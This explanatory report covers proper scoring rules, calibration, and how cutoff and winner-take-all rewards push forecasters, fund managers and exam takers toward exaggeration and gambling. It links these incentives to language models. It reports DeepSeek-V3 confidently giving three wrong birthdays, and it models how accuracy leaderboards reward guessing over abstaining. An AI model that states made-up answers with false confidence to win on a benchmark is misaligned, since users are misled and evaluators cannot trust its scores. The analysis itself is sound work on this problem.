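# How winner-take-all and cutoff rewards encourage guessing and overconfidence

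## Honest probabilities and how they are scored

Forecasters, exam takers and language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) all give answers that may be wrong, and other people score those answers for accuracy. If only the top scorer wins a prize, or only a correct answer earns a point, a bold guess can have a better chance of reward than an honest statement of doubt. Meteorologists have worried about versions of this problem for more than seventy years, and researchers at OpenAI now argue that it is one reason language models make things up.

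Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and she is competing against one rival for a single prize. She expects the rival to report 90%, so she reports 97%. An honest report of 80% would beat the rival only if the event doesn't happen, while any report above 90% would win if it does. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) work through a case like this in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*.

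A student does not know the answer to an exam question. A wrong answer scores zero, the same as a blank, so he writes something plausible.

In the third case, from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn, but the model expressed no doubt about any of them.

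### Reports, confidence and calibration

A reporter is anyone or anything that states a belief or an answer and gets a reward for it, such as the forecaster, the student or the model. The forecaster gives a probability report, which is a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) for the chance that something happens. If there are several possible outcomes, the report is a list of such numbers adding up to 1.

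Most answers don't state a probability, but they still imply a degree of confidence. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a bluffer who writes "September 30" when the honest answer is "Sometime in autumn." A reporter can also abstain, or decline to answer, most plainly by saying "I don't know." In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also count a request for more context as abstention. A reliable human assistant would make such a request when asked about an unfamiliar acronym.

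A single probability report is hard to fault, because a forecaster who says 70% may have been right to say so even if the event does not happen. Many reports together can be checked for calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the claims come true. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the claims she makes at 70% should come true. She is overconfident if her stated or implied confidence is higher than the rate at which she is right, as when claims she makes at 97% come true 80% of the time.

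An overconfident forecaster may be honest: she may sincerely believe things at 97% and be wrong far more than 3% of the time. The forecaster in the contest, who believes 80% and says 97%, is exaggerating, which means reporting a probability further from 50% than her belief. (Hedging is the opposite, reporting a probability closer to 50%, or to what rivals say, than one's belief.) Sincere overconfidence and exaggeration look the same in a record that contains only reports and outcomes. Better information might correct the sincere forecaster's beliefs, but it wouldn't stop the contestant from exaggerating, because she already knows that 97% is too high.

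Good forecasting requires more than calibration. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper from the US Weather Bureau, lists ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who had said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated on those ten, because the 30% claims came true 30% of the time, but the forecasts would not have distinguished the rainy days from the dry ones. The 30% here is the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, which anyone can estimate from past weather records.

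A second forecaster might give five of the occasions a 60% chance of rain and the other five 0%. If all three wet occasions are among the first five, she is exactly as well calibrated as the first forecaster, because it rains 60% of the time when she says 60% and never when she says 0%. Her forecasts are also much more useful. Brier likewise noted, about a longer run of 85 rain forecasts, that a good match between stated and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, and that judging this also requires knowing how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0% or 100%.

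### A rule that makes lying pay, and a definition

We need a single number that rises with both calibration and the ability to tell one case from another. A scoring rule is a formula that calculates such a number from a reported probability and an outcome. The obvious candidate is a score equal to the probability the reporter gave to what happened. If she gives sun a 70% chance and the sun comes out, she scores 0.7.

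Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, shows what goes wrong. Suppose a weather forecaster believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. If she reports exactly that, her expected score (the average of the possible scores, each weighted by how likely she thinks it) is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54.

If she claims instead to be certain of sun, she scores 1 with probability 70% and 0 otherwise, for an expected score of 0.70. She has no rivals to beat and no cutoff to reach, so the scoring formula alone gives her a reason to exaggerate as much as the scale allows.

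Brier complained that forecasters could find themselves "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to work out the weather. He wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to say anything except what they thought. Such a score is now called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. A rule that gives every forecast a score of zero is proper, because honesty does no worse than any other report, but it is not strictly proper and gives forecasters no reason to be honest.

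### The Brier proof

Brier's rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The result is a loss, so smaller is better. Witkowski and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better, and this report uses "Brier score" to mean their version. The same stated probability minimizes the expected loss and maximizes the expected score.

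Let p be the probability the reporter believes and r the one she reports. If the event happens, which she thinks has probability p, her loss is (1 − r)². If it does not, her loss is r². So her expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

Multiplying out gives p − 2pr + r², which can be rearranged as

(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The reporter cannot change p(1 − p), because it depends only on her belief, p. The other part of her expected loss, (r − p)², is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. Her expected loss is therefore lowest only when she reports what she believes, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

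If a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives her an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 1.0 gives a loss of 0 if the event happens and 1 if it does not, so her expected loss is 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. The exaggeration raises her expected loss by 0.04, the square of the 0.2 difference between her report and her belief. Hedging down to 0.6 raises it by the same amount, because the increase depends on the size of the difference and not its direction.

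The rearranged formula also shows why one of the two rain forecasters scores better than the other. If it rained on a share p of the occasions when somebody said r, the average loss on those occasions is again (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term now measures miscalibration, and it is zero for both forecasters. The second term shrinks as p gets closer to 0 or 1. The constant 30% forecast has an average loss of 0.21, while the forecaster who separated the five doubtful occasions from the five dry ones has 0.12. The ten real forecasts did better than either, at about 0.095. Brier also tried a constant 20%, because a forecaster does not know in advance how often it will rain and has to rely on climate records. That did slightly worse than the constant 30%, with a loss of 0.22. (Brier added the squares for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his own figures are twice as large, 0.42 for the constant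 30% forecast and 0.19 for the real ones.)

The Weather Bureau had been using the score for some months on experimental six-hour forecasts of rain and snow. Some of the staff disliked it. Brier attributed this partly to misunderstanding and partly to disillusionment, as the forecasters discovered how rarely they could forecast rain with any confidence.

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, because any curve that bends upward throughout gives one. Neyman presents this result as a theorem of the mathematician Leonard Savage. The curve shows an honest reporter's expected score for each possible belief p. For the Brier score, it stands at 1 when p is 0 or 1 and drops to 0.75 at p = 0.5. A reporter who believes p but reports r has an expected score equal to the height, at p, of the straight line that touches the curve at r. Because the curve bends upward, this line lies below it everywhere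 except at r, so a false report always has a lower expected score than an honest one.

The other well-known rule is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the reporter gave to what actually happened. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good and credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general idea of propriety, in 1956. The log score punishes false certainty much more harshly than the Brier score, whose worst possible loss is 1. A reporter who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. Waghmare and Ziegel list Good Judgment Open as a public forecasting site that uses the Brier score and Metaculus as one that uses the log score.

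### What the hit rate misses

Many people first think of a forecasting record as a hit rate, the share of questions on which the side the reporter favoured came about. The hit rate does not measure how strongly she favoured that side. Reports of 51% and 99% both earn one point if the event happens and zero if it does not, though anyone deciding whether to hold a wedding outdoors would treat them very differently.

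The three rules give the following expected scores to a reporter who believes an event is 80% likely. "Stated probability" is the rule from the weather example, where the score is the probability the reporter gave to the outcome that occurred.

| Report | Brier score | Stated probability | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.756 | 0.506 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.800 | 0.560 | 0.80 |
| 80% (honest) | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.80 |
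| 97% | 0.811 | 0.782 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.80 |

Only the Brier column peaks at the honest report. The stated-probability column keeps rising until the report reaches false certainty. The hit-rate column is flat, so the hit rate is proper but not strictly proper, meaning that an honest report scores as well as an exaggerated one but no better. This makes it a weak defence against exaggeration, because any small reason to sound sure, such as impressing a client, is enough to make exaggerating worthwhile. Benchmark accuracy, the usual grade for language models, is closely related to the hit rate.

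### What the proof takes for granted

Brier's proof is correct, but it depends on an assumption about the reporter, namely that she wants a high expected score and nothing else.

Even when a forecaster is paid in proportion to her score, she may have a reason to hedge. Suppose she believes an event is 80% likely. If she reports 80%, she earns 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. If she reports 60%, she earns 0.84 or 0.64. Given her belief, reporting 60% earns less on average, but she may prefer it if she hates a bad result.

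The proof also assumes that she answers the question. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that a forecaster who cares about her average loss can improve it by choosing which questions to forecast. If her average so far is 0.16, she does better to skip a question with a true chance of 70%, because even a forecast of exactly 70% has an expected loss of 0.21. A proper rule encourages her to report honestly, but it gives her no reason to choose the questions where people most need help.

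The larger difficulty is that forecasters are often rewarded for something other than the score itself. Witkowski and colleagues observe that payments by proper score are rare outside experimental laboratories, and that most real forecasting takes place in competitions with prizes for those at the top. In these competitions, an honest report still gives the best expected Brier score, as the proof shows, but exaggerating worsens it only slightly. The expected loss is the square of the exaggeration, so shading a report by five percentage points loses only 0.0025. The forecaster who believes 80% but reports 97% loses just 0.029, and if her rival reports 90%, she raises her chance of the prize from 20% to 80%.

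The same difference between the honest report and the rewarded one appears in three settings: forecasting contests that pay only the leaders, exams and AI benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong, and reinforcement learning in which a program checks a language model's answers and training makes rewarded behavior more likely.

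## Why a prize for passing a line makes risk pay

A student who needs 60 points to pass an exam gains nothing more by scoring 95 than by scoring 60, and loses no more by scoring 20 than by scoring 59. This is a cutoff reward, which depends only on whether a result passes a line. A winner-take-all contest rewards only the reporter with the highest total score, or only the top few, so it also has a line, but its position depends on how well the rivals do. In both cases, the reporter's average score matters less than her chance of passing the line, and she can sometimes improve that chance by making her score less predictable.

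### The chance of passing

Suppose a reporter's total over many questions roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with average m and standard deviation s. The standard deviation measures how far her total typically lands from its average, and "spread" is a shorter name for it. We can write her total as m + sZ, where Z is a random draw from a bell curve with average 0 and spread 1. She passes a line at c if Z is greater than (c − m)/s. Because the curve is symmetric, the chance of that is

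Φ((m − c)/s),

where Φ(x) is the chance that Z falls below x.

The fraction (m − c)/s gives her distance from the line, measured in spreads. A larger s shrinks that distance, which moves her chance of passing towards 50%. That is good news for a reporter below the line and bad news for one above it. With the line at 80, the chances are:

| Average score | Spread of 5 | Spread of 10 |
|---|---|---|
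| 70 | 2% | 16% |
| 80 | 50% | 50% |
| 90 | 98% | 84% |

A reporter who averages 70 would gain from doubling her spread even if it lowered her average to 68. She would then pass about 12% of the time, roughly five times as often as before. Her chance would drop back to 2% only if her average fell to 60. A reporter who averages 90 with a spread of 10 gains from reducing her spread. If she halved it and lost two points of average, her chance of passing would rise from 84% to about 95%. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, compare this with sport, where a team that is behind tries long shots and a team that is ahead slows the game down. They show that a leading forecaster can gain in the same way by hedging.

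A forecaster can widen the spread of her scores with very little loss in her average. Under the Brier score, a report of r, with r above one half, scores 2r − 1 more if the event happens than if it does not, so if she believes the probability is p, her score has a spread of (2r − 1)√(p(1 − p)). If she believes 80% and reports it, her average score is 0.84 and her spread is 0.24. If she reports 90%, her average drops to 0.83 and her spread rises to 0.32. Over 100 such questions with unrelated outcomes, her average total falls from 84 to 83 while her spread grows from 2.4 to 3.2. Smaller exaggerations add even more spread for each point lost, because the added spread is proportional to the exaggeration while the loss is proportional to its square.

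Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, also conclude that contestants should maximize variability from a weak position and minimize it from a strong one, here for contests with several rounds, handicaps and uncertain targets. The paper also finds that moderate variability is best in some cases in between.

### Why most contestants are below the line

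Most candidates may be comfortably above a fixed pass mark, but most contestants can't be comfortably above the line when there is only one prize. Each has to beat the best of the rivals' scores, and that score rises with the number of rivals. Suppose every rival averages 70 with a spread of 5. Another contestant, who also averages 70, can choose a spread of 5 or 10.

| Number of rivals | Average score of the best rival | Chance of winning, spread of 5 | Chance of winning, spread of 10 |
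|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 77.7 | 9% | 23% |
| 100 | 82.5 | 1% | 11% |

The extra spread doesn't change her chance of winning against one equal rival, but it makes her about eleven times as likely to win against a hundred. Her rivals can work this out too. If they all double their spread, everyone's chance returns to where it started, and the organizer is left with a noisier ranking in which the winner's score is a weaker measure of skill.

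Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, find that contestants should prefer a riskier performance when fewer than half of them win and a safer one when more than half do. With equally good contestants this follows from the formula, since a prize for the top tenth puts the line well above the typical score, while a prize for the top nine tenths puts it well below. The paper also points out that contestants can take risk by being different from the others. A contestant who is behind and copies the leader's answers will stay behind, so contestants should try to differ from the others when there are few winners and stay similar when there are many. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, describe a similar temptation among economic forecasters. The most accurate forecaster gets a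 disproportionate share of public attention, so forecasters may exaggerate what they privately know to stand out if they turn out to be right.

The number of rivals also affects how large a lead must be before settling is the better choice. Suppose a leader can either settle for a total of exactly 72 or take a gamble that averages 72 with a spread of 10, while each rival averages 70 with a spread of 10. Against one rival, settling wins 58% of the time and gambling wins 56%. Against two rivals, settling wins 34% and gambling wins 39%, because the better of the two rivals' totals averages almost 76, which is above her 72. If both her options are raised from 72 to 80, settling is again the better choice against two rivals, winning 71% of the time compared with 63% for gambling.

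Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, prove a general version of this for contestants who can add risk without penalty, up to some limit. With two contestants, whoever leads at the halfway point should always play safe. With three or more, everybody should start with as much risk as possible, and the trailing contestants should stay at that level. The leader should cut her risk only if her lead is large enough, and the lead she needs grows with the number of rivals.

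### Guessing without any taste for risk

An exam that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else encourages guessing even when there is no pass mark and every point counts. If a student has a 20% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and a blank earns nothing. Because a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, even a student who hates risk should guess.

A penalty for wrong answers can remove this incentive but not the contestant's, though people often treat the two as the same. Suppose each question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. A blind guess then earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 points on average, the same as a blank, so a student who only wants points has no reason to guess blindly.

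With a pass mark of 60, a student who is sure of 57 points and knows nothing about the twenty remaining questions will fail if he leaves them blank, but has about a 9% chance of passing if he guesses them all. A student who is sure of 63 points and knows nothing about her remaining twenty should leave them blank, because guessing would give her about a 7% chance of failing. For both students, guessing adds zero points on average and only widens the range of possible scores.

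An AI leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy can combine the two incentives. Suppose a model reliably answers 700 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the other 300. It scores 700 if it abstains on those and averages 760 if it guesses, with a standard deviation of about 7. Most of the gain comes from the fact that blanks score nothing, and would be there without any ranking. But if the top model has 765, the spread also matters to the developer, because it gives the guessing model roughly a one-in-five chance of taking first place.

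The quarter-point penalty would remove the 60-point gain but not the second incentive. The model would average 700 whether or not it guessed, but a developer trailing a rival that scored 705 would still have about a one-in-four chance of overtaking it by guessing, and no chance by abstaining.

### Do fund managers gamble when they are behind?

For some thirty years, economists have tested whether people behave as the formula prescribes for a contestant who cares only about the prize. Much of that work concerns mutual funds, which pool investors' money and pay a manager to invest it. A fund's fee is usually a percentage of the money it holds, and new money goes mostly to the year's best performers, while poor performers lose little. Managers' bonuses often follow a similar pattern. In *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, an article for strategy+business, Keith Brown and Laura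 Starks give the example of a manager who earns a bonus of 100% of salary for finishing in the top quarter of similar funds, 50% for the next quarter and nothing for the bottom half. A manager in the bottom half late in the year has little to lose by taking more risk.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested whether funds that are behind mid-year then take more risk, treating each calendar year as a separate contest among 334 growth-oriented funds. They split the funds at the median return for the first part of the year, usually January to July, and again at the median change in risk, measured by how much the standard deviation of returns changed afterwards. If performance had no effect on later risk, a quarter of all funds would be mid-year losers with an above-median change in risk. Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2001), in *On the Empirical Evidence of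 Mutual Fund Strategic Risk Taking*, report that the share in this sample rose from 22.43% in 1980–1982 to 31.22% in 1989–1991, when about 62% of the losers had an above-median change in risk. Over the whole period the share was significantly above 25%, but all of the effect came from the later years. Brown and colleagues attributed the trend to the growth of the industry and the closer attention investors were paying to performance.

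The measurements were rough, though, because half a year of monthly returns gives only about six numbers to estimate a fund's volatility from. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, instead used daily returns for 230 US stock funds between 1985 and 1995. He got the same result as Brown and colleagues when he combined the daily returns into monthly ones, but the result disappeared when he used the daily returns directly. Busse traced the difference to autocorrelation, which means that one day's return tends to be related to the next day's. This distorts volatility estimates based on monthly returns.

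Goriaev and colleagues found a different fault. The usual significance test treats each fund as independent evidence, but many funds hold similar shares, so their returns move together. In their sample of 811 funds, the standard test found significant gambling by losers in every year from 1987 to 1991, and a significant effect in the opposite direction in 1977, 1978, 1983 and 1993. They then simulated 10,000 sets of returns in which funds moved together as they really do but no manager reacted to rankings. Compared with those simulations, only one year out of 19 was still significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce.

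Schwarz (2012) challenged the sceptics in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, arguing that ranking funds by mid-year return also sorts them by how much risk they have been taking. In a rising market, for example, risky funds tend to be near the top. If their unusually high risk then falls back to normal, winners appear to be deliberately playing safe. After correcting for this bias, Schwarz found that mid-year losers did raise their risk.

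The largest of these studies uses daily returns and examines leaders and losers separately. Chen and colleagues tested their theory on 58,419 fund-years from 1999 to 2022, comparing funds only with others of the same style. Funds in the top fifth at the end of June cut their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points relative to funds in the middle in the second half of the year. Leaders with bigger leads cut it more, and the average cut was about twice as large in December alone. These results fit the theory, although 0.42 points is small for funds whose volatility averages 20%.

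The bottom fifth also cut their risk, by 0.34 points, although in theory they should have kept it as high as possible. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers who do badly enough may fear for their jobs. The threat of dismissal creates a second, lower line, and a manager still above it has a reason to be careful even if she has no hope of a bonus. Another explanation is that funds with extreme returns in either direction had been taking unusual risks, which then fell back without managers choosing to reduce them. Chen and colleagues reply that risk falls more steeply with distance among leaders than among losers, which is some evidence that the leaders cut risk deliberately.

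The original claim, that losing managers gamble, is still in doubt after several changes of method. The evidence is better that leaders become cautious, particularly those far ahead and close to the finish. The arithmetic of passing a line is undisputed, but the studies differ on how strongly managers respond to it when they have other concerns, and on whether a response this small can be detected in fund returns.

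Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by setting the rewards themselves and watching what people choose. *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Both tournament pay and a ranking increased risk-taking among the professionals who were behind. The students responded only to tournament pay.

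People in contests may also take risks that the prize does not justify. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of participants played that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took less risk when the experimenters reduced the number of contestants or stopped telling them what each round's winner had done.

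## How forecasters misreport when only the winner is paid

A forecaster can take more risk just by reporting a different number, whereas a fund manager has to buy different shares. With one question and one rival, the forecaster can easily work out what to report. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, she believes the probability is 80% and expects her rival to report 90%. Any report above 90% raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80%. Reporting 91% is as good as reporting 100%, because her chance of winning depends only on whether her report is above or below her rival's.

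She will rarely know the rival's report exactly, though she may be able to guess at it, as the winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest did by modeling the other entries. Suppose she has no idea, and thinks the rival's report is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, whether or not the event happens. If she believes p and reports r, she wins if the event happens and the rival is below r, or if it doesn't happen and the rival is above r. Her chance is

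pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r.

If a forecaster's true belief is 0.8 and she reports a probability of r, her chance of winning is 0.2 + 0.6r. That is 68% if she reports honestly and 80% if she claims to be certain. Her chance keeps rising as she raises r above her true belief.

Adding questions does not necessarily remove the incentive to misreport. Witkowski and colleagues describe a contest with any number of questions and rivals in which everyone reports 50% on every question but the last. Everyone scores the same on those questions, so the last one decides the prize. The forecaster believes the event in that question is 80% likely, and her rivals all report more than 80%, up to 90%. By her estimate, an honest report again has a 20% chance of winning, because it wins only if the event does not happen, while a report of 100% has an 80% chance.

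### When the score matters too

Most forecasters care about more than a prize. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modeled a forecaster who maximizes a weighted mix of her proper score and a bonus for being the best. They found that she should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than she believes.

A simple version shows how far. Let w be the weight on winning and 1 − w the weight on the Brier score, and keep the rival whose report could be anything. The forecaster then maximizes

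(1 − w)[1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²] + w[(1 − p) + (2p − 1)r],

and her best report, unless it would go past 0 or 1, is

r = p + w(2p − 1) / (2(1 − w)).

With a weight of 0.2 on winning, she reports 62.5% when she believes 60%, and 87.5% when she believes 80%. She reports her actual belief only when it is exactly 50%. Even a tiny weight on winning changes her report, because small exaggerations lower her expected score so little.

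Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that this behavior can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. In the example, events that she reports at 87.5% happen 80% of the time. They add that a decision maker who adjusts for the misreporting can still end up with calibrated probabilities. That is true here, but the adjustment can't fully recover her beliefs. She reports every belief of 90% or more as 100%, so nobody can tell afterwards whether she believed 91% or 99%. If she cares only about winning, she reports every belief above 50% as 100%, and her report shows only which side she favours.

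### Economists who stand out and economists who blend in

Economic forecasters usually predict a quantity, such as next year's growth, instead of a probability. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) modeled two rewards that push these forecasts in opposite directions.

In both models, forecasters share public information, and each also has a private signal, such as her own research. Suppose the public information points to growth of 2%, one forecaster's research points to 4%, and the two are equally precise. Her honest forecast is 3%, halfway between them.

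The first model is a contest among a very large number of forecasters, in which the closest forecast wins and forecasters who are equally close share the prize. If everyone else is honest, their forecasts bunch towards 2%, because they all give the public information some weight. Consider what happens if our forecaster moves slightly above 3%. Her chance of being exactly right hardly changes, since 3% is the peak of her bell curve and the curve is flat at its peak. The number of rivals she would have to share with starts to fall immediately, so she gains by moving. The others can reason the same way, and they all drift away from the public view until they reach an equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing her own forecast alone. Each then puts a weight of

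C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / (2ν)

on her private signal, where τ is the precision of the signal and ν the precision of the public information. (Precision is one divided by the square of the spread.) When the two are equal, C is about 0.62 instead of the honest 0.5, and she forecasts 3.24%. The exaggeration here is a move away from what everybody knows, not away from 50%. If there is no public information for rivals to bunch around, honesty is an equilibrium.

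The second model has no prize. Forecasters want to seem well informed to employers and clients, who judge each forecaster by comparing her forecast with what happened. If they expect honesty, they will infer from a forecast of 3% that her private signal was 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she would rather they thought her signal had been 3%, which would probably look more accurate. She therefore reports 2.5%, as an honest forecaster with a 3% signal would. In general, the weight on her signal falls from τ/(τ + ν) to the square of that fraction.

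This shading only works if the market believes her forecast is honest. Once the market expects shading, she has a reason to shade again, and Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium reveals her signal fully. In one equilibrium, she says only whether her signal was above or below the public expectation. If the public information and the signal each have a spread of one percentage point, the market expects about 2.56% when she says "above" and about 1.44% when she says "below". These forecasts aren't biased towards 2%, but they leave out most of what she knows. The result assumes that forecasters don't know how good they are. Someone who knows she is talented has a reason to exaggerate, because well-informed forecasters differ more from the public expectation.

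Unusually high forecasts should tend to be too high in the contest model, but too low in the model with reputational shading. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that empirical work at the time had found a strong tendency for such forecasts to be too high, which fits the contest model.

Exaggeration may help people who average the forecasts. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, found that the average of contestants' forecasts was more accurate than the average of honest ones. In the growth example, suppose the true figure is 4% and the errors in many private signals cancel out. The average honest forecast is 3%, because every forecaster has used the same public information and averaging cannot remove its influence. The average contest forecast is closer, at 3.24%. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently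 beat the simple average in practice and can take advantage of honest reports.

### Why a cleverer fixed rule does not solve the problem

Witkowski and colleagues prove that an organizer cannot make honesty strictly better than every other report by switching to another deterministic rule for picking the winner. A rule is deterministic if the same reports and outcomes always produce the same winner.

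The proof is a counting argument. With one yes-or-no question and the rivals' reports held fixed, there are four possibilities for any report the forecaster makes: it wins whatever the answer, never wins, wins only if the answer is yes, or wins only if it is no. But she can choose from infinitely many probabilities. Among any five of them, at least two must win under exactly the same answers, so a forecaster who believes one of the two does just as well by reporting the other. With m questions there are 2^(2^m) possibilities (16 for two questions, 256 for three), which is always a finite number, so the argument still works.

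The theorem shows only that under a deterministic rule, some false report does as well as the truth, not that it does better. For example, if the prize goes to whoever registered first, forecasters can't gain by lying, but they have no reason to be honest either. Showing that the usual rule rewards lying requires an example like the one with 80% and 90%. Organizers who want honesty to be strictly best have to include some randomness, as lottery-based rules do.

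The theorem also requires honesty to be best whatever the rivals do. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, require only that honesty be best when everyone else is honest. They prove that a deterministic contest can meet this standard if it scores contestants against the truth without noise. One example is a contest to estimate a quantity when everyone's errors follow a bell curve and there is no shared prior information. This agrees with Ottaviani and Sørensen, whose contestants are honest when there is no public view to set themselves apart from.

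Yes-or-no events can never qualify, because the outcome is always 0 or 1, even when the best possible forecast is 80%. Srinivasan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case where forecasts cluster tightly around one value but the noisy outcome usually lands far to one side or the other. A forecaster who reports a value just outside the cluster, on either side, wins nearly half the time. They call this outflanking, and the forecaster does it when she passes a rival at 90%.

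### Do many questions restore honesty?

This might matter little in a contest with hundreds of questions, where luck tends to even out. Monroe and colleagues quote a line from Aldous (2019), *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, as an example of a widespread belief: "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'". Aldous was describing a forecaster who wants the best expected score, and near the end of the article he says that a player whose only aim is to win should not report truthfully.

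In his own simulations, luck still had a large effect after 100 questions. He gave 300 honest contestants different levels of accuracy, from perfect knowledge of the true probabilities to typical errors of 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestant never won. The best forecasters made nearly identical reports and got nearly identical scores, while some of the many less accurate ones scored higher because their errors happened to be in the direction of what occurred. For instance, if every true probability is 50%, a perfect forecaster scores exactly 75 out of 100 under the Brier score. Someone who reports 40% or 60% at random averages 74 but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster.

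Aldous warns that his model treats contestants' errors as unrelated, whereas people working from the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. When he removed the near-perfect forecasters, better contestants did win more often than worse ones, but less reliably than he thought people would expect.

The belief is still partly right, as the algebra of the Brier proof shows. If a forecaster reports the same probability r on every question and a share f of the events happen, her average loss is again (r − f)² + f(1 − f). The second term is the same for everybody, so among forecasters who each stick to one number, the one whose number is closest to f wins.

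Suppose two forecasters both believe that every event has an 80% chance, but the first reports 80% throughout and the second reports 90%. The second forecaster wins if more than 85% of the events happen. With a single question, she wins if the event happens, which is 80% of the time. With 100 questions, the share that happen will probably be near 80%, and her chance of winning is only about 10%. With 1,000 questions, it is close to zero. In both of these longer contests, she would do better to report 80% and tie, which would give her an even chance at the prize.

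### The leader who hedges

Monroe and colleagues show that the belief fails when one forecaster is much better than the others. In their model, forecasters predict tosses of biased coins. One forecaster knows the bias of every coin. Her rivals know nothing, so they believe each side has a 50% chance. We call the less likely side of each coin "the event", so the informed forecaster believes every event has the same probability p, below one half. Her rivals don't know which side is less likely.

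With one coin and one rival, nobody is honest in equilibrium. The informed forecaster reports 0%, and the rival reports either 0% or 100%, choosing between them at random. Half the time the rival also says 0%, and they tie, which gives each of them half a win. The other half of the time the rival says 100%, and the informed forecaster wins if the event doesn't happen. Her chance of winning is therefore

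½ × ½ + ½ × (1 − p) = 3/4 − p/2.

If p is 0.2, she wins 65% of the time. If both had reported honestly, she would have said 20%, he would have said 50%, and she would have won 80% of the time. The rival knows nothing about the coin, but he raises his chance of winning from 20% to 35% by pretending to be certain.

The equilibrium is complicated even with two coins. For p between one third and one half, the informed forecaster sometimes reports 50% on both coins and sometimes 0% on one and 50% on the other, but never what she believes. Monroe and colleagues leave the equilibrium for longer contests as an open problem, but they prove that it can't be close to honest.

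Suppose the rivals all report 50% and p is 0.3. If the informed forecaster reports 30% on every coin, she wins as long as f, the share of events that happen, is below 40%, the midpoint between her number and theirs. If she hedges halfway towards her rivals and reports 40%, she wins as long as f is below 45%. Over 100 coins, this cuts her chance of losing from about 1.7% to less than 0.1%. If she were sure the rivals would report exactly 50%, she could hedge even further and report 49%.

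The full proof allows the rivals to be only roughly honest, and lets reports vary from coin to coin. A set of m reports is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and each possible set of outcomes is a corner. The forecaster whose point is nearest the corner that comes up has the best total Brier score. Let p* be halfway between p and one half. If f is no higher than p*, the hedged report is nearer to the outcome than any rival's roughly honest report, so hedging wins for certain. If f is higher than p*, the hedged report is nearer to the outcome than the informed forecaster's own roughly honest report, so she can't do worse by hedging. She does better in at least one outcome, so a roughly honest report is never her best choice.

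"Roughly honest" here means that a forecaster's reports differ from her beliefs by less than ε, taking the square root of the average squared difference. The main condition on ε is

ε < ½ − √(p*(1 − p*)) − 2/√m.

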